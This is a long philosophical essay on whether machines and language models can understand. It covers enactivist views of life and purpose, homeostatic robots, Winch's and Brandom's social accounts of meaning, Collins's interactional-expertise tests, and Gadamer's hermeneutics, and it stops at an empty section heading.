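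The second step is harder to justify than it looks. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it and goes out when the wax is gone, but nobody thinks the flame has a point of view from which wax is good. Enactivists can reply that a flame doesn't regulate itself, but regulation is a physical process too, which leaves the question of why adding it should produce a purpose. According to *Living systems*, the interaction between organisms and their environments doesn't justify enactivists' talk of purposes. Barrett, writing about the role of value in the theory, asks whether it restores real purpose to biology or only explains more cleverly why organisms seem to have purposes. Froese and Ziemke concede that metabolism doesn't logically entail a meaningful perspective, and ask readers to judge the claim that it leads to one by how coherent the resulting theory is.

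The bacterium is an awkward example for the enactive account. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food, and that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still swim towards it. The receptors involved evidently respond to the chemical and not to how well the cell is doing. (Bacteria also have receptors that respond to their energy supply, which fit the enactive account better.) The natural explanation is that swimming towards galactose helped the bacterium's ancestors to feed. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory explains the frog's response to flies in the same way, by a history of selection rather than by the animal's present danger.

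### Torpedoes and thirsty robots

Froese and Ziemke directed their argument at robotics researchers who believed they had already solved the problem of meaning. These researchers built robots whose movements change what they sense, which in turn guides their next movements. Froese and Ziemke agreed that meaning requires such a loop but denied that it is enough.

Jonas's example was a torpedo that steers towards a ship and corrects its course when the ship turns. It pursues a goal, but the goal belongs to the navy. Giving a machine something that looks like a motive doesn't obviously make the goal its own. The researcher Domenico Parisi described a robot with two extra inputs, one for hunger and one for thirst, which affect what the robot does next. Froese and Ziemke think it is at best a metaphor to say that the robot wants a drink. The robot would have behaved the same way if Parisi had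 labelled the second input "boredom".

Paul Bourgine and John Stewart had proposed a more generous view. They were willing to call a robot moving around on a table cognitive as long as it kept moving and didn't fall off. Froese and Ziemke object that an experimenter could add the rule that it must stay on the left half of the table. The robot would then stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, even though crossing made no difference to it. This argument works well for the added rule but less well for the edge of the table, since a fall might break the robot whatever anybody thinks.

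Froese and Ziemke reply that even a robot that can break doesn't have to do anything to exist. A robot that is switched off is still there the next morning, while a living being that stops operating is no longer a living being. They describe the robot's way of existing as "being by being" and the organism's as "being by doing". The contrast is real but not as sharp as they suggest. Bacterial spores can lie dormant for years and then start growing, and doctors freeze human embryos and thaw them later. A defender can say that the spore must eventually resume its activity to become a bacterium again, but that still means an organism can survive a complete pause, much as the robot does.

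Language models are clearly in the same category as the robot. A trained model is a file of numbers that stays the same whether or not anyone runs it. The model's answers don't produce or repair those numbers. Its survival does depend in one sense on what it does, because a company may delete a model that answers badly.

### Growing an agent instead of building one

Froese and Ziemke derive two design principles from their diagnosis. An artificial system must generate its own identity, as a cell does when it makes its membrane. It must also actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to a limit it must stay within to survive.

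Froese and Ziemke call the first principle the "hard problem" of enactive AI because it seems to exclude the usual methods. An engineer who assembles a robot decides what the robot is, and one who evolves robots by running an algorithm over many generations must still specify, at least roughly, what counts as one robot. Neither lets the agent produce itself. Froese and Ziemke conclude that engineers would have to design an *environment* in which an agent forms, which might require the kind of chemistry found in real metabolism. They expect a practical benefit, since a self-producing system maintains everything about itself, including the mechanism that does the maintaining, whereas a thermostat regulates a room's temperature but can't replace its own broken sensor.

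The second principle is much easier to satisfy on its own. In an experiment that Di Paolo published in 2000, simulated robots evolved to approach a light, using artificial neurons that changed their connections whenever their activity left a certain range. Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right sensors. The robots moved away from the light at first, but some later approached it again, even though their evolution had never included such a swap. They were impressively flexible, but no robot's existence depended on keeping its neurons within the range. By Froese and Ziemke's standard, such robots regulate themselves but have nothing to regulate themselves for.

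### Whether the machine has to be alive

Thompson's own concepts may allow machines to understand without being alive. He distinguishes autopoiesis from *autonomy*. A network of processes is autonomous if the processes depend on one another and together sustain the network as a unit. Cells are autonomous, but Thompson says that nervous systems, immune systems and insect colonies are too, although, unlike cells, they don't produce a material boundary around themselves. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) warn that the label "autopoietic enactivism" could be misleading because the theory has moved beyond its origins in autopoiesis.

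Wheeler thinks this makes the living material dispensable. Sense-making comes from autonomy together with adaptivity, and autopoiesis adds only that the system and its boundary are material. He imagines organisms whose building blocks sustained themselves as units but weren't autopoietic, and argues that their thoughts would have as good a basis in nature as ours. One can reply that any real point of view must have some self-producing matter at its centre, and Wheeler finds a hint of this in Di Paolo. But anyone who gives this reply has to explain what the matter contributes, which is hard to see if autonomy already supplies the self and adaptivity supplies the difference between better and worse for it.

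Wheeler and Di Paolo had already disagreed about where a mind stops. On the *extended mind* hypothesis, a person's thinking can include things outside the body, such as a notebook. Wheeler argued that enactivists can't accept this, because they hold that mind extends exactly as far as life does, and an organism's life ends at its membrane. In *Extended Life*, Di Paolo (2010) agrees that the two views are incompatible but rejects Wheeler's reasons. In his view, cognition is a relation between an organism and its surroundings, so it has no location, inside or outside the membrane.

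If Di Paolo is right, enactivism leaves more room for machines than it first appears to. A language model that helps a woman understand her diagnosis could take part in her sense-making, although it makes no sense of anything by itself. An enactivist could then say that the woman understands her diagnosis partly because of the model's help, while denying that the model understands it.

Another suggestion is to simulate a precarious body in a computer, such as a cell that has a leaky membrane and dies when its simulated sugar runs out. Searle would say that nothing has died, just as nobody gets wet in a simulated storm. Froese and Ziemke treat simulations as tools for thinking, and report that enactivists disagree about whether a model of a self-producing system could itself be self-producing. A programmer's ability to restore the simulated cell from a saved copy can't be the difference that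 matters, because a man whose heart doctors can restart still has a great deal to lose. Someone who denies that the simulated cell has anything to lose has to rely on the fact that it is made of computation, and if Wheeler is right about material boundaries, that needs a further argument.

A physical robot that maintained itself would avoid this dispute, and nothing in the enactive account rules one out. Wolfendale (2021) goes further in *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, arguing that people who insist on flesh haven't found any property that makes it the only medium of thought. He thinks they use flesh as a mark of authenticity, to exclude minds they don't want to accept.

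### Who sets a goal and whom it serves

Enactivists say that a machine's goals aren't its own because its designers chose them. But bacteria didn't choose to seek sugar, and people don't choose to feel hunger. Natural selection gave them these goals, as Dennett pointed out about our intentionality. The objection applies to Froese and Ziemke because they count a survival limit that comes from an evolutionary algorithm as externally imposed, and it isn't obvious why one that comes from natural evolution should be different.

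They would answer that natural selection works only on individuals that already exist and reproduce. Robots in an evolutionary experiment continue to exist because a computer stores their descriptions, while bacteria have to keep themselves going. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the criterion for what makes a goal one's own. The criterion is now whether one's continued existence depends on achieving the goal, rather than where the goal came from.

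Many goals that are clearly an animal's own fail this test. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims upstream, spawns and dies. A woman on hunger strike may know that she is killing herself, but her goal is still her own. Enactivists can reply that people maintain convictions and a way of life as well as a metabolism, and that giving in might destroy the person she has tried to be. This reply is plausible and fits Thompson's broad notion of autonomy. But an account that relies more on convictions relies less on metabolism, and a machine might have settled commitments without having a metabolism.

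Tool-using agents make the question practical, since they set themselves goals that no person has specified. An agent that has to book a flight to Lisbon may decide to look for the traveller's passport number. This subgoal has a point only because of the traveller's aims, since if she cancels the trip, there is no reason left to find the number. One can argue that it therefore has no meaning apart from those aims. But the subgoal's point depends on her aims in the same way when a clerk in a travel agency does the job, and he, like the court interpreter, can understand a purpose he doesn't share. An enactivist will say that the clerk has aims of his own, such as keeping his job, but those explain why he looks for the number, not how he knows what a passport does.

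### Machines with needs

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building machines that have something to lose. They took their model from *homeostasis*, the process by which an organism keeps conditions such as its temperature within the limits it can survive. They suggested making robots from soft materials with sensors throughout, so that a robot would register damage to its body and have to regulate its own condition. Damasio has long argued that feelings express the state of the body, and he and Man thought such robots might come to have something equivalent to feelings. Their design proposal doesn't establish that the robots would feel anything.

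Software can have a simpler version of such needs. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin worked out a theory of reward in animals on which a result is rewarding if it brings the body closer to its preferred state. For a robot that prefers a battery level of 80%, a basic formula of this kind is

reward = (80 − *b*₁)² − (80 − *b*₂)²,

where *b*₁ is the level before an action and *b*₂ the level afterwards. Charging from 30% to 40% earns 2,500 − 1,600 = 900. Charging from 70% to 80% earns only 100, and going on to 90% costs 100. The same ten points of charge are therefore worth more to a robot that is running low, as food is worth more to a hungry animal. Even so, an engineer chose the number 80. If the battery is itself only a number in a program, we are back with Parisi's thirsty robot.

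In a 2022 experiment, Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tried to build need more closely into neural networks that classify pictures of handwritten digits or clothes. In an ordinary network, a mistake affects the network only through the training signal. In theirs, the things the network classified could also alter its learning rate, so recognising them correctly helped it regulate its ability to learn. The researchers then kept changing which labels went with which pictures. The self-regulating networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

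This is some evidence that vulnerability can be useful to a learner, but it isn't clear that the vulnerability itself caused the improvement. A well-timed change in learning rate helps a network that must quickly forget old labels, and an engineer could presumably arrange that without putting anything at risk. Although the network learned new labels sooner, it didn't learn anything more about clothes, such as what people wear them for.

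In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) assess current methods on two conditions: whether a system can judge its own behaviour, and whether the standard it uses is its own. A program that learns from labelled examples meets neither, because people supply both the labels and the judgment. In reinforcement learning, which Sutton helped found, a program learns from rewards for what it does. It does better on the first condition because it learns to assess a whole course of action by what it leads to, but the reward still comes from outside. Some programs rely less on outside rewards because they reward themselves for getting better at predicting or controlling their surroundings. Even so, Rafiee and Sutton conclude that autonomy in the full enactive sense "remains unrealized".

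They also say that language models can't evaluate their own outputs without external signals. That seems too strong for a model that has learned to catch its own impossible results, though it learned to do so through training that others designed.

Rafiee and Sutton don't build a system, and they leave open what self-maintenance would mean for one. It might mean keeping a machine's battery charged, its hardware in good condition, or its learned skills intact. An agent that kept new training from erasing its old skills would be maintaining itself in the last sense, but Jonas probably would not have recognised this as a life.

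None of these systems clearly understands more *because* it has needs. Suppose staff charge one of two identical warehouse robots, while the second has to find its own power and loses its memory if it fails. The second will probably learn more about batteries because it has more reason to explore them. If an engineer then copied everything it had learned into the first robot, as one did with the agent that had learned a game, the first could explain battery failures as well as the second, although a flat battery puts it in no danger. A need can make a learner pay attention, as walking may have done for Held and Hein's kittens, without being part of what the learner ends up understanding. An enactivist who denies that the first robot understands batteries would have to show what its understanding lacks because it is not in danger.

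### From sugar to algebra

Even if metabolism fully explained why sugar matters to a bacterium, it wouldn't explain how a student understands that if 3*x* + 5 = 20, then *x* = 5. Nothing about her survival makes 5 right and 6 wrong. If a tyrant promised to feed her only if she answered 6, that answer would help her survive, but it would still be wrong.

Enactivists don't claim that metabolism fully explains understanding. Thompson describes sense-making as the natural root of intentionality, and Froese and Ziemke say that their two requirements are necessary but not sufficient, and that they expect to add more. An account of cells shouldn't have to supply a theory of algebra. But the claim that metabolism is *necessary* for understanding anything does apply to algebra, so enactivists owe some reason to think that a system without a metabolism couldn't understand the equation. The fact that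 every mathematician so far has been alive is weak evidence, because mathematicians also share traits, such as having a liver, that have no apparent bearing on understanding algebra.

Wolfendale usefully distinguishes what enables thought from what limits it. Counting on our fingers may have helped us start using numbers, but that doesn't mean numbers are forever tied to fingers. His example is a theorem of Stephen Smale's, which implies that one can turn a sphere inside out without creasing it if the surface may pass through itself. No physical ball can do this, and at first nobody could picture how to do it. Several mathematicians, including Bernard Morin, who was blind, eventually worked it out together.

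Morin and his colleagues could work on the same problem because they held one another's attempts to the same standards of proof. They could not have relied on a common way of seeing the sphere, and they did not judge their success by whether it met a bodily need.

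## Membership in a shared practice

Peter Winch thought that nobody could follow a standard, as Morin and his colleagues did, without other people who could point out mistakes. In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), he used this idea against sociologists who hoped to understand a society by finding statistical laws in its behaviour. He wrote that someone could know how probable each Chinese word is without understanding Chinese, or even realising that it is a language. Winch held that understanding what people say or do means grasping its point.

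### Buying wood by the area

One of Winch's examples comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Some people stack logs in piles of different heights and charge for each pile by the area it covers. Forty logs stacked four high cover as much ground as ten logs in a single layer, so spreading the forty out flat makes them four times as expensive. If a visitor protests, the sellers may say that of course one pays more for more wood. Wittgenstein imagines trying to show them their mistake by rearranging a small pile into a wide one, but they might just agree that it is now a lot of wood and costs more.

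An observer could work out that price is proportional to area and predict every sale, yet have no idea what these people are doing. Winch argues that more sales records would improve the predictions but would not make the custom any more intelligible.

He seems right about the formula. But suppose a traveller reports that the ground is sacred and that buyers are really paying for the part of it their wood has touched. The custom now makes some sense, even to someone who has never bought a log there. The observer needed to know the point of the practice, which somebody else could explain. This also limits what the example shows about language models, because their training text, unlike a record of piles and prices, is full of people explaining why they do what they do.

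Winch himself conceded that a historian can partly understand courtly love, the medieval code of a knight's devotion to a lady, without being able to live by it. According to Hacker in *Wittgenstein and the Autonomy of Humanistic Understanding*, Wittgenstein held that to understand a religious or ethical utterance properly, one has to grasp its role in the form of life it belongs to. A historian can grasp that role from outside. But Winch said "partly", and the historian may still not understand what it is like to be bound by the code.

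### Rules and mistakes

Winch's deeper reason for bringing in other people is an argument about rules. A teacher writes 1, 3, 5, 7 and asks a pupil to continue. The pupil writes 9, which fits the formula 2*n* − 1. But the four numbers also fit

2*n* − 1 + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4),

which gives 33 in fifth place. So the examples don't settle the rule. Writing down the intended formula only postpones the difficulty, because the pupil has to know how to apply it, and a second formula for applying the first would raise the same question. Sooner or later she must simply go on in the right way. The argument then runs:

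1. To use a word with a meaning is to follow a rule for using it.
2. A person follows a rule only if she could make a mistake, so what is right must be able to differ from what seems right to her.
3. If she alone decides what is right, the two can't differ.
4. Other people who share the practice make the difference possible, because they can reject what she does.
5. So using words with a meaning depends on other people.

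Pettit (2000), in *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science*, thinks this is broadly right but too quick. A solitary person might notice that some circumstances distort her judgement, find a way to tell when they do, and treat her judgements in good circumstances as the standard for the rest. If she called a shape regular in poor light, she could then be wrong even with nobody there to correct her. Pettit doesn't think Winch has ruled this out, and accepts only that among human beings other people do in fact provide the checks.

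This revision considerably weakens the argument against machines, because we can't infer from a fact about humans what a different kind of learner needs. A programmer can learn of a mistake from a crash, without anyone's disapproval. Shanahan combines correction by other people with correction by the world, since the speakers he contrasts with a bare model belong to a community and can also settle disagreements by checking the world they share.

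People have corrected chat models on an enormous scale by choosing between their answers during training, but it is less clear that the models treat this as correction. Winch's rule-follower takes other people's reactions as a sign that she may have gone wrong, whereas a training program just adjusts the model's parameters. A model is more like the rule-follower within a conversation, where it can check a sum after being told it is wrong, and then either accept the criticism or defend its answer.

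Pettit accepts that understanding people requires taking the position of a participant, "at least in imagination". But he rejects Winch's further claim that sociologists discover social laws in roughly the way logicians discover rules of reasoning, by spelling out ideas that people already have. Nobody can learn whether unemployment raises crime just by grasping what work and theft mean to those involved. So a statistician who never joins in may understand something about a society that its members don't.

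### The parrot and the speaker

Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), gives a more exact account of what members of a linguistic community do. A parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees a red thing might sort colours as reliably as a person, but Brandom doesn't think it claims anything. A woman who says "That's red" takes on a *commitment*. She is also committed to the thing being coloured, and she can't consistently add that it is green all over. If someone asks how she knows, she has to give a reason. If she has a good one, she is *entitled* to the claim, and other people may repeat it on her authority.

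Brandom compares conversation to a game in which players keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements. Understanding a claim means being able to keep that score, which requires knowing what follows from the claim, what it rules out, and what would justify it.

A text-only language model is nearly the opposite of the parrot. It has no contact with red things, but it can state what follows from a thing's being red and what would count against it. If the parrot lacks only skill with inferences, a good language model has much of what the parrot lacks. But commitment is also a status, like being in debt. A calculator can work out the interest on a loan without owing money, and a language model might likewise work out the consequences of claims without being committed to any of them.

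### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asked ChatGPT where the novelist Honoré de Balzac married. It named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then said that Balzac had not been in Rome that day, that his bride had been in Berdychiv too, and that a fan who wanted to visit the town where he married should go there. (In another trial it said Paris.)

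Frankish judges such answers by a deliberately generous standard, which he takes from Dennett. A system has a belief or a desire if attributing it lets us predict the system's behaviour in a way we otherwise couldn't. By this standard ChatGPT has millions of beliefs, including that Balzac married in Berdychiv. Frankish nevertheless denies that it informs, advises or warns anyone. People do these things because they want to affect one another, and those wants come from needs that a chatbot doesn't have. The only desire he grants it is to play what he calls the "chat game", in which the player produces replies that would be cooperative in a human conversation. ChatGPT makes a move in this game when it names Berdychiv, as a chess computer does when it takes a bishop.

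The appeal to needs doesn't fit well with Frankish's own standard. A chess computer has no needs either, but he still credits it with a desire to play chess because this predicts its moves. So the question should be whether attributing any further desire to a chatbot would help predict what it does. Frankish argues well that it wouldn't if the chatbot does nothing but chat. He says we attribute more to people because their words are connected with so much else they do.

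Tool-using agents have some of these connections. After reporting that a flight is full, an agent may search for another, pay for it and check the confirmation. We can predict the search by attributing to the agent a desire to get the traveller to Lisbon, but not by attributing a desire to play the chat game. By Frankish's standard, then, the agent has at least one goal outside the game, and "The flight is full" may be a report that serves that goal. *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* argues that turning text into text isn't sufficient for understanding, because people understand text through its use in meaningful contexts. This argument is harder to apply to the agent, because buying a ticket is such a use, even if the agent does it by producing text.

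Cappelen and Dever's method leads to the bolder answer that ChatGPT can make statements, if it obviously answered the question about Balzac and answering it meant stating where he married. But Frankish denies that ChatGPT answered the question, and the transcript would look the same whichever view is right.

Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn take an intermediate position in *AI Assertion*. They argue that a system can assert things only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and if the people it deals with can impose sanctions on it. They think models that developers have trained further for accuracy may meet the first requirement but not the second.

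A Canadian case shows what the second requirement involves. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's rules didn't allow this, so it refused to pay, and it suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that idea and ordered the airline to compensate him, so it was the airline that was held to the chatbot's words. This isn't conclusive, because the airline would probably have had to pay for a clerk's mistake too. But a manager could also have reprimanded the clerk, who might have apologised to Moffatt and taken more care with the next customer.

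It is hard even to say what one would be sanctioning. Frankish mentions that the speaker might be the model running on some server, or only a short-lived activation of it in a single chat. If a chatbot promises on Monday never to use a certain word again, a new chat on Tuesday may have no record of the promise. An agent with a lasting memory and a regular job is easier to hold to its word, because people can look up what it said last month and stop trusting it with difficult work. A navigation app that gives bad directions loses users too, but the agent can also answer the complaint, explain what it did and change its method, which is much of what Brandom asks of a speaker. It seems reasonable to say that such an agent makes assertions, at least of a limited kind. Anyone who still objects that it doesn't mind losing people's trust is requiring that things matter to the agent, in addition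 to its membership in the practice.

### Language as something people do together

Brandom's scorekeepers could in principle do everything in writing. Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann (2024) think this leaves out most of what language is. They belong to the enactive tradition and regard language as an activity, so they deny that any body of text could capture it fully. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) lists the three features they emphasise. Language draws on a speaker's bodily capacities and history, more than one participant regulates it, and whether it will continue is uncertain, which has consequences for those involved. Birhane and McGann argue that language models have none of these features and so aren't linguistic agents in the way people are.

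Their example is "algospeak", the disguised vocabulary people use to keep platforms' software from removing their posts. They may write "unalive" for "kill", then find another word when the software starts removing posts that contain "unalive". Someone who misjudges which words are safe can lose an audience or an income. A language model doesn't risk these losses, and it learns "unalive" only after people have invented it.

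This is a good account of how such words come about, but a reader who first sees "unalive" years later can understand it without having risked anything. The example is therefore better evidence about what a community needs to make a language than about what an individual needs to understand one.

*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* turns the three features into conditions that engineers can build into a system and inspect, and claims that some existing artificial systems meet them all. In these systems, the body that takes part in an exchange is also the body whose prospects the exchange affects. Enactivists may fairly object that the danger to such a body is no more real than the thirst of Parisi's robot, but this objection concerns precariousness and gives no reason to think that machines can't participate.

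Another enactive account, *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026), describes how people adopt one another's ways of speaking. A woman who borrows a colleague's phrase is at first channelling the colleague. If she keeps using it, it may become part of her own way of speaking. By this account, a language model has no voice of its own that a phrase could become part of, although people can give it something that emulates a voice.

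A more radical proposal treats understanding as an activity that typically involves several agents, rather than as a state of any one of them. When a driverless car slows at a crossing, a pedestrian steps forward, and the car stops, it is natural to say that the two reached an understanding about who would go first. We can say so without deciding whether the car has a mind, which helps when a machine is competent in some respects and hopeless in others. But the proposal doesn't cover every case. When two people carry a sofa upstairs, one may understand why it won't go round the corner while the other keeps pushing, and to explain this difference we need to describe each person separately.

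### Doing language without understanding it

In *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, Wallis (2026) proposes that language models do language rather than understand it. He starts with another of Wittgenstein's examples, in which a builder calls out "slab!" and a child has learned to bring one. Wallis thinks the child needn't at first take the word to refer to anything, since the sound is merely connected with an activity. If the builder keeps asking for three blocks and then a pyramid, the child may pick up the pyramid before the builder calls for it. The builder supposes they share a plan to build a tower, but the child may only be predicting what comes next.

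According to Wallis, a lot of ordinary thinking is like this. Soviet psychologists once showed an illiterate peasant a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and asked which belonged together. The peasant refused to separate the tools from the log, because one can't build anything without wood. He was thinking of the practice of building rather than a category of things. Wallis suggests that language models complete practices in the same way, and that they have no symbol grounding problem because practices consist of activities.

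The last step doesn't follow. The child predicts activities it can carry out with its own hands, whereas a language model predicts words, most of which people wrote about their own activities. Wallis himself remarks that these models don't pick up blocks. He also suggests that they recommend glue on pizza because they have never tasted glue, and that is the sort of mistake one would expect from a system with a grounding problem. His claim that they don't represent things is also doubtful, because changing "spider" to "ant" inside a model changed the number of legs it reported.

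People sometimes take part in language without understanding it. A guest at a foreign funeral can copy the responses at the right moments with no idea what they mean. Brandom would test the guest's understanding by asking what the words commit the mourners to. A language model can often answer that question, so it isn't in quite the same position as the guest.

### Learning a field by talking

Mourners and builders learn the words and the activities together. The sociologist Harry Collins has studied what happens when someone learns only the words. From the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, but did none of the physics himself. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of the detector project LIGO. Collins, relying on the views of a disaffected LIGO scientist, said the physicists didn't yet understand the noise in a 40-metre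 prototype well enough to build four-kilometre detectors. Barish replied that the hundredfold increase in length would itself gain a factor of a hundred, and that the rest was engineering.

Collins called his ability to hold such conversations *interactional expertise* and distinguished it from the *contributory expertise* of people who can do the work. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise revisited I*, trace the idea to their reading of Winch. They agree that a community's language grows out of its practices, but they claim that an individual can learn the language without the practices. They imagine a talking lion cub raised by a human family. Lions left to themselves would have no word for chairs like ours, because their knees don't bend as ours do, but the cub would learn from the family to recognise chairs and talk about them.

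Collins and Evans also propose a "strong interactional hypothesis", which holds that a person who has only talked with practitioners can, in principle, become so fluent that no purely verbal test would distinguish them from a practitioner. They don't claim that talk teaches anyone to build a detector. If the hypothesis is true, taking part in a practice isn't necessary for understanding it, at least for the kind of understanding that can be shown in conversation.

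They tested this with a version of Turing's imitation game. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* describes how a real expert puts questions to several people, including the sociologist. In Collins's own test, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same questions in writing, and nine researchers in the field compared the answers without knowing who had written which. *Nature* reported in 2006 that seven of them couldn't decide and two took Collins for the physicist. The result is striking, but only two judges made a choice, and if they had tossed coins, both would have chosen Collins a quarter of the time. Written answers also don't show whether their author could do the calculations or would notice a fault in the equipment.

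In the colour-blindness test, each judge had normal colour vision and questioned two people, one who also had normal vision and one who was colour-blind but pretended not to be. The judges couldn't tell which was which. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes the researchers' explanation that colour-blind people have been immersed in other people's talk about colour all their lives. When the team reversed the roles, people with normal vision had much more trouble pretending to be colour-blind, presumably because they rarely hear colour-blind people talk about what they see. *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports the same overall pattern, in which people who were well socialised in a group's language passed for practitioners and others did not.

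The reversed game suggests that the judges could detect a pretender when there was something to detect. But most colour-blind people confuse only some colours and see others well, so this isn't a case of learning from talk alone. Blindness is a harder test. When Collins and Evans began testing blind people in 2007, they didn't really believe their own hypothesis and wanted to find where it failed. They were surprised that it held up. They have since said that it needs modifying for some conditions present from birth, because these affect early brain development.

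These tests, together with Bedny's studies of blind people's knowledge of colour, are good evidence that people can understand a practice without taking part in it. But all the participants had lived among people who shared the practice and talked about it, so understanding may still require membership of some kind.

### How much body a talker needs

Collins and Dreyfus agreed for many years that computers couldn't be intelligent, but for different reasons. They quarrelled about Madeleine, a blind woman who had learned from books that people read to her. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger thought her body was crucial, since it gave her a sense of front and back. Collins was more impressed by how fluent she had become with so little bodily activity. He thought computers failed because nobody could socialise them.

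Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, separates two claims. The first is that a language depends on the bodies of the community that speaks it, and the second is that an individual member can learn the language without having that sort of body. The first claim is plausible, since we would have different words for colours if our eyes worked differently. The second is plausible for the lion cub, but Madeleine's case can't establish how widely it applies. Sacks wasn't investigating this question when he wrote about her, as Collins and Evans admit, and no human being has ever learned to speak without a body of some sort.

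Language models are the first fluent speakers with no body at all, which counts against Dreyfus and Selinger but is awkward for Collins too. He can explain the fluency, because a community of people with bodies produced the text they were trained on. But he has said that a person can fully understand a practice through language alone, and he tests this understanding by conversation. Because he has given up the requirement of a body, his case against machines must rest entirely on socialisation.

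### What physicists don't write down

In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins acknowledges "startling improvements in language handling" but replies that much of what experts know is never written down. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), Collins and Thorne return to a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave scientists explained why they ignored a paper from the fringes of the field. The scientists relied largely on *tacit knowledge*, which people have without being able to state it fully, acquired mostly by talking within a small, closed group. Collins and Thorne argue that language models don't have access to such talk. As *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises their view, the models have improved largely because people have written down more of their discourse, so the intelligence is really the people's.

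*Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) reports a related experiment. The researchers gave a language model ten papers from viXra, an online archive that accepts almost anything, and asked it about gravitational waves. It answered that LIGO had detected genuine events, but that these were best interpreted as variations in a field's intensity or oscillations of the vacuum. The answers sounded as professional as an expert's. ChatGPT 5.1, which didn't depend on those ten papers, gave answers that matched the experts'.

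The experiment shows that fluency is poor evidence of good judgement, but it doesn't show that the model lacked membership in the practice, since a bright student who had read only those ten papers might well give the same answers. ChatGPT answered correctly, and the researchers point out that the existence of gravitational waves is now well established, so the correct answers are widely available in print. A fairer test of Collins and Thorne's argument would use a new paper that specialists had dismissed in conversation but nobody had yet criticised in print.

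Other failures of language models don't need a social explanation. *More problems of large language models* traces 13 kinds of failure mainly to where the models get their information, but classes six as simple technical mistakes. Engineers can presumably correct many of these without making the model a member of a shared practice.

There is also disagreement about what tacit knowledge is. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire it in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, which requires that a system's internal structure account systematically for a range of its answers. Davies denied that neural networks had such a structure, but the experiments that exchanged one concept for another inside Claude are some evidence for Budding's view. Her view hardly contradicts Collins's, since a model could have the right structure and still not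 know which physicists their colleagues have stopped taking seriously.

Someone could record the physicists' meetings and train a model on the transcripts. If the model then had their judgement, all it had lacked was data, and membership would matter only as a way of getting it. Collins can reply that he learned by talking with the physicists rather than by overhearing them. They argued with him, and he found out from their reactions when he had said something foolish. The imitation games don't show which explanation is right, because none compared people who had joined in such conversations with people who had only listened. A chat model also gets reactions from the people it talks to, but its parameters normally stay the same afterwards, whereas years of correction by physicists made Collins able to argue with Barish.

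## Being changed by what one understands

The change in Collins may have been only a by-product of learning the physicists' field. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that we fully understand a text or a person only if we are open to letting them change us. They think an observer who isn't open to this has at best collected facts.

### Reading with something at risk

Hans-Georg Gadamer, a student of Heidegger's, made this claim about reading in *Truth and Method* (1960). Take a modern reader of Sophocles' *Antigone*, in which a young woman buries her brother against the king's orders and dies for it. The reader already has ideas about family, law and conscience, or she could make nothing of the plot. Many of them come from a tradition that plays like *Antigone* helped to form. Gadamer calls such ideas "prejudices", in the old sense of judgments that one makes before all the evidence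 is in. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can read without prejudices, and most readers don't know which ones they have.
2. A reader discovers a prejudice when the text goes against it.
3. A text can challenge what she thinks about its subject only if she treats what it says as possibly true.
4. So to understand what the text says about its subject, she has to put her own views of that subject at risk.

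A reader who treats *Antigone* only as a record of what Athenians believed can learn something surprising about Athenians, but not about duty. Gadamer compares this attitude to that of an examiner in an oral examination. The examiner wants to know what the candidate thinks about heat, and doesn't expect to learn anything about heat.

The third step is questionable. An examiner can fully understand a candidate's answer, including why it is wrong. A historian of astrology has to see why a planet's position seemed relevant to a king's health, but she needn't risk believing that it was. Winch allowed his historian of courtly love a partial understanding on similar terms. Gadamer's argument works better for someone who wants to know whether Antigone was right, but even then it requires only openness to changing one's mind. A reader who seriously reconsiders her view of duty and keeps it has understood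 the play as well as one who changes her mind.

### Meanings that neither person intended

Unlike a play, a person can respond to someone trying to understand them. De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007), in *Participatory Sense-Making*, extended the enactive account of organisms to encounters between people. One of their examples is a conversation over a video link with a short delay. A woman praises a presentation. Hearing no immediate reply, she expects disagreement and adds that it was good if you like that kind of work. Her colleague, who may have liked it as much as she did, then agrees in the same lukewarm tone, and they arrive at an opinion that perhaps neither of them held at the start.

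De Jaegher and Di Paolo use the term *participatory sense-making* for people coordinating their activities in this way and so producing meanings that none of them could have produced alone. The interaction must acquire some life of its own, as when two people in a corridor keep stepping to the same side and so keep each other there, though both want to leave. Each person must also remain autonomous. In a couple dance the follower lets her partner lead, but if she gave up all control, he would just be moving her around the floor like a doll.

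They also cite a 1985 experiment in which babies and their mothers saw each other over a double video link. When the researchers replaced the live picture with a recording of the mother from earlier in the same session, the babies became upset. The recording showed the same smiles, but the mother was no longer responding to what the baby did. Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. If the result is right, it shows that babies notice whether someone is responding to them, but not that understanding a person happens between two people rather than in each of them.

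The video call may even count against the theory. The two colleagues misunderstood each other, but a technician who knew about the delay could have explained the exchange without taking part in it.

### The horse trainer and the park bench

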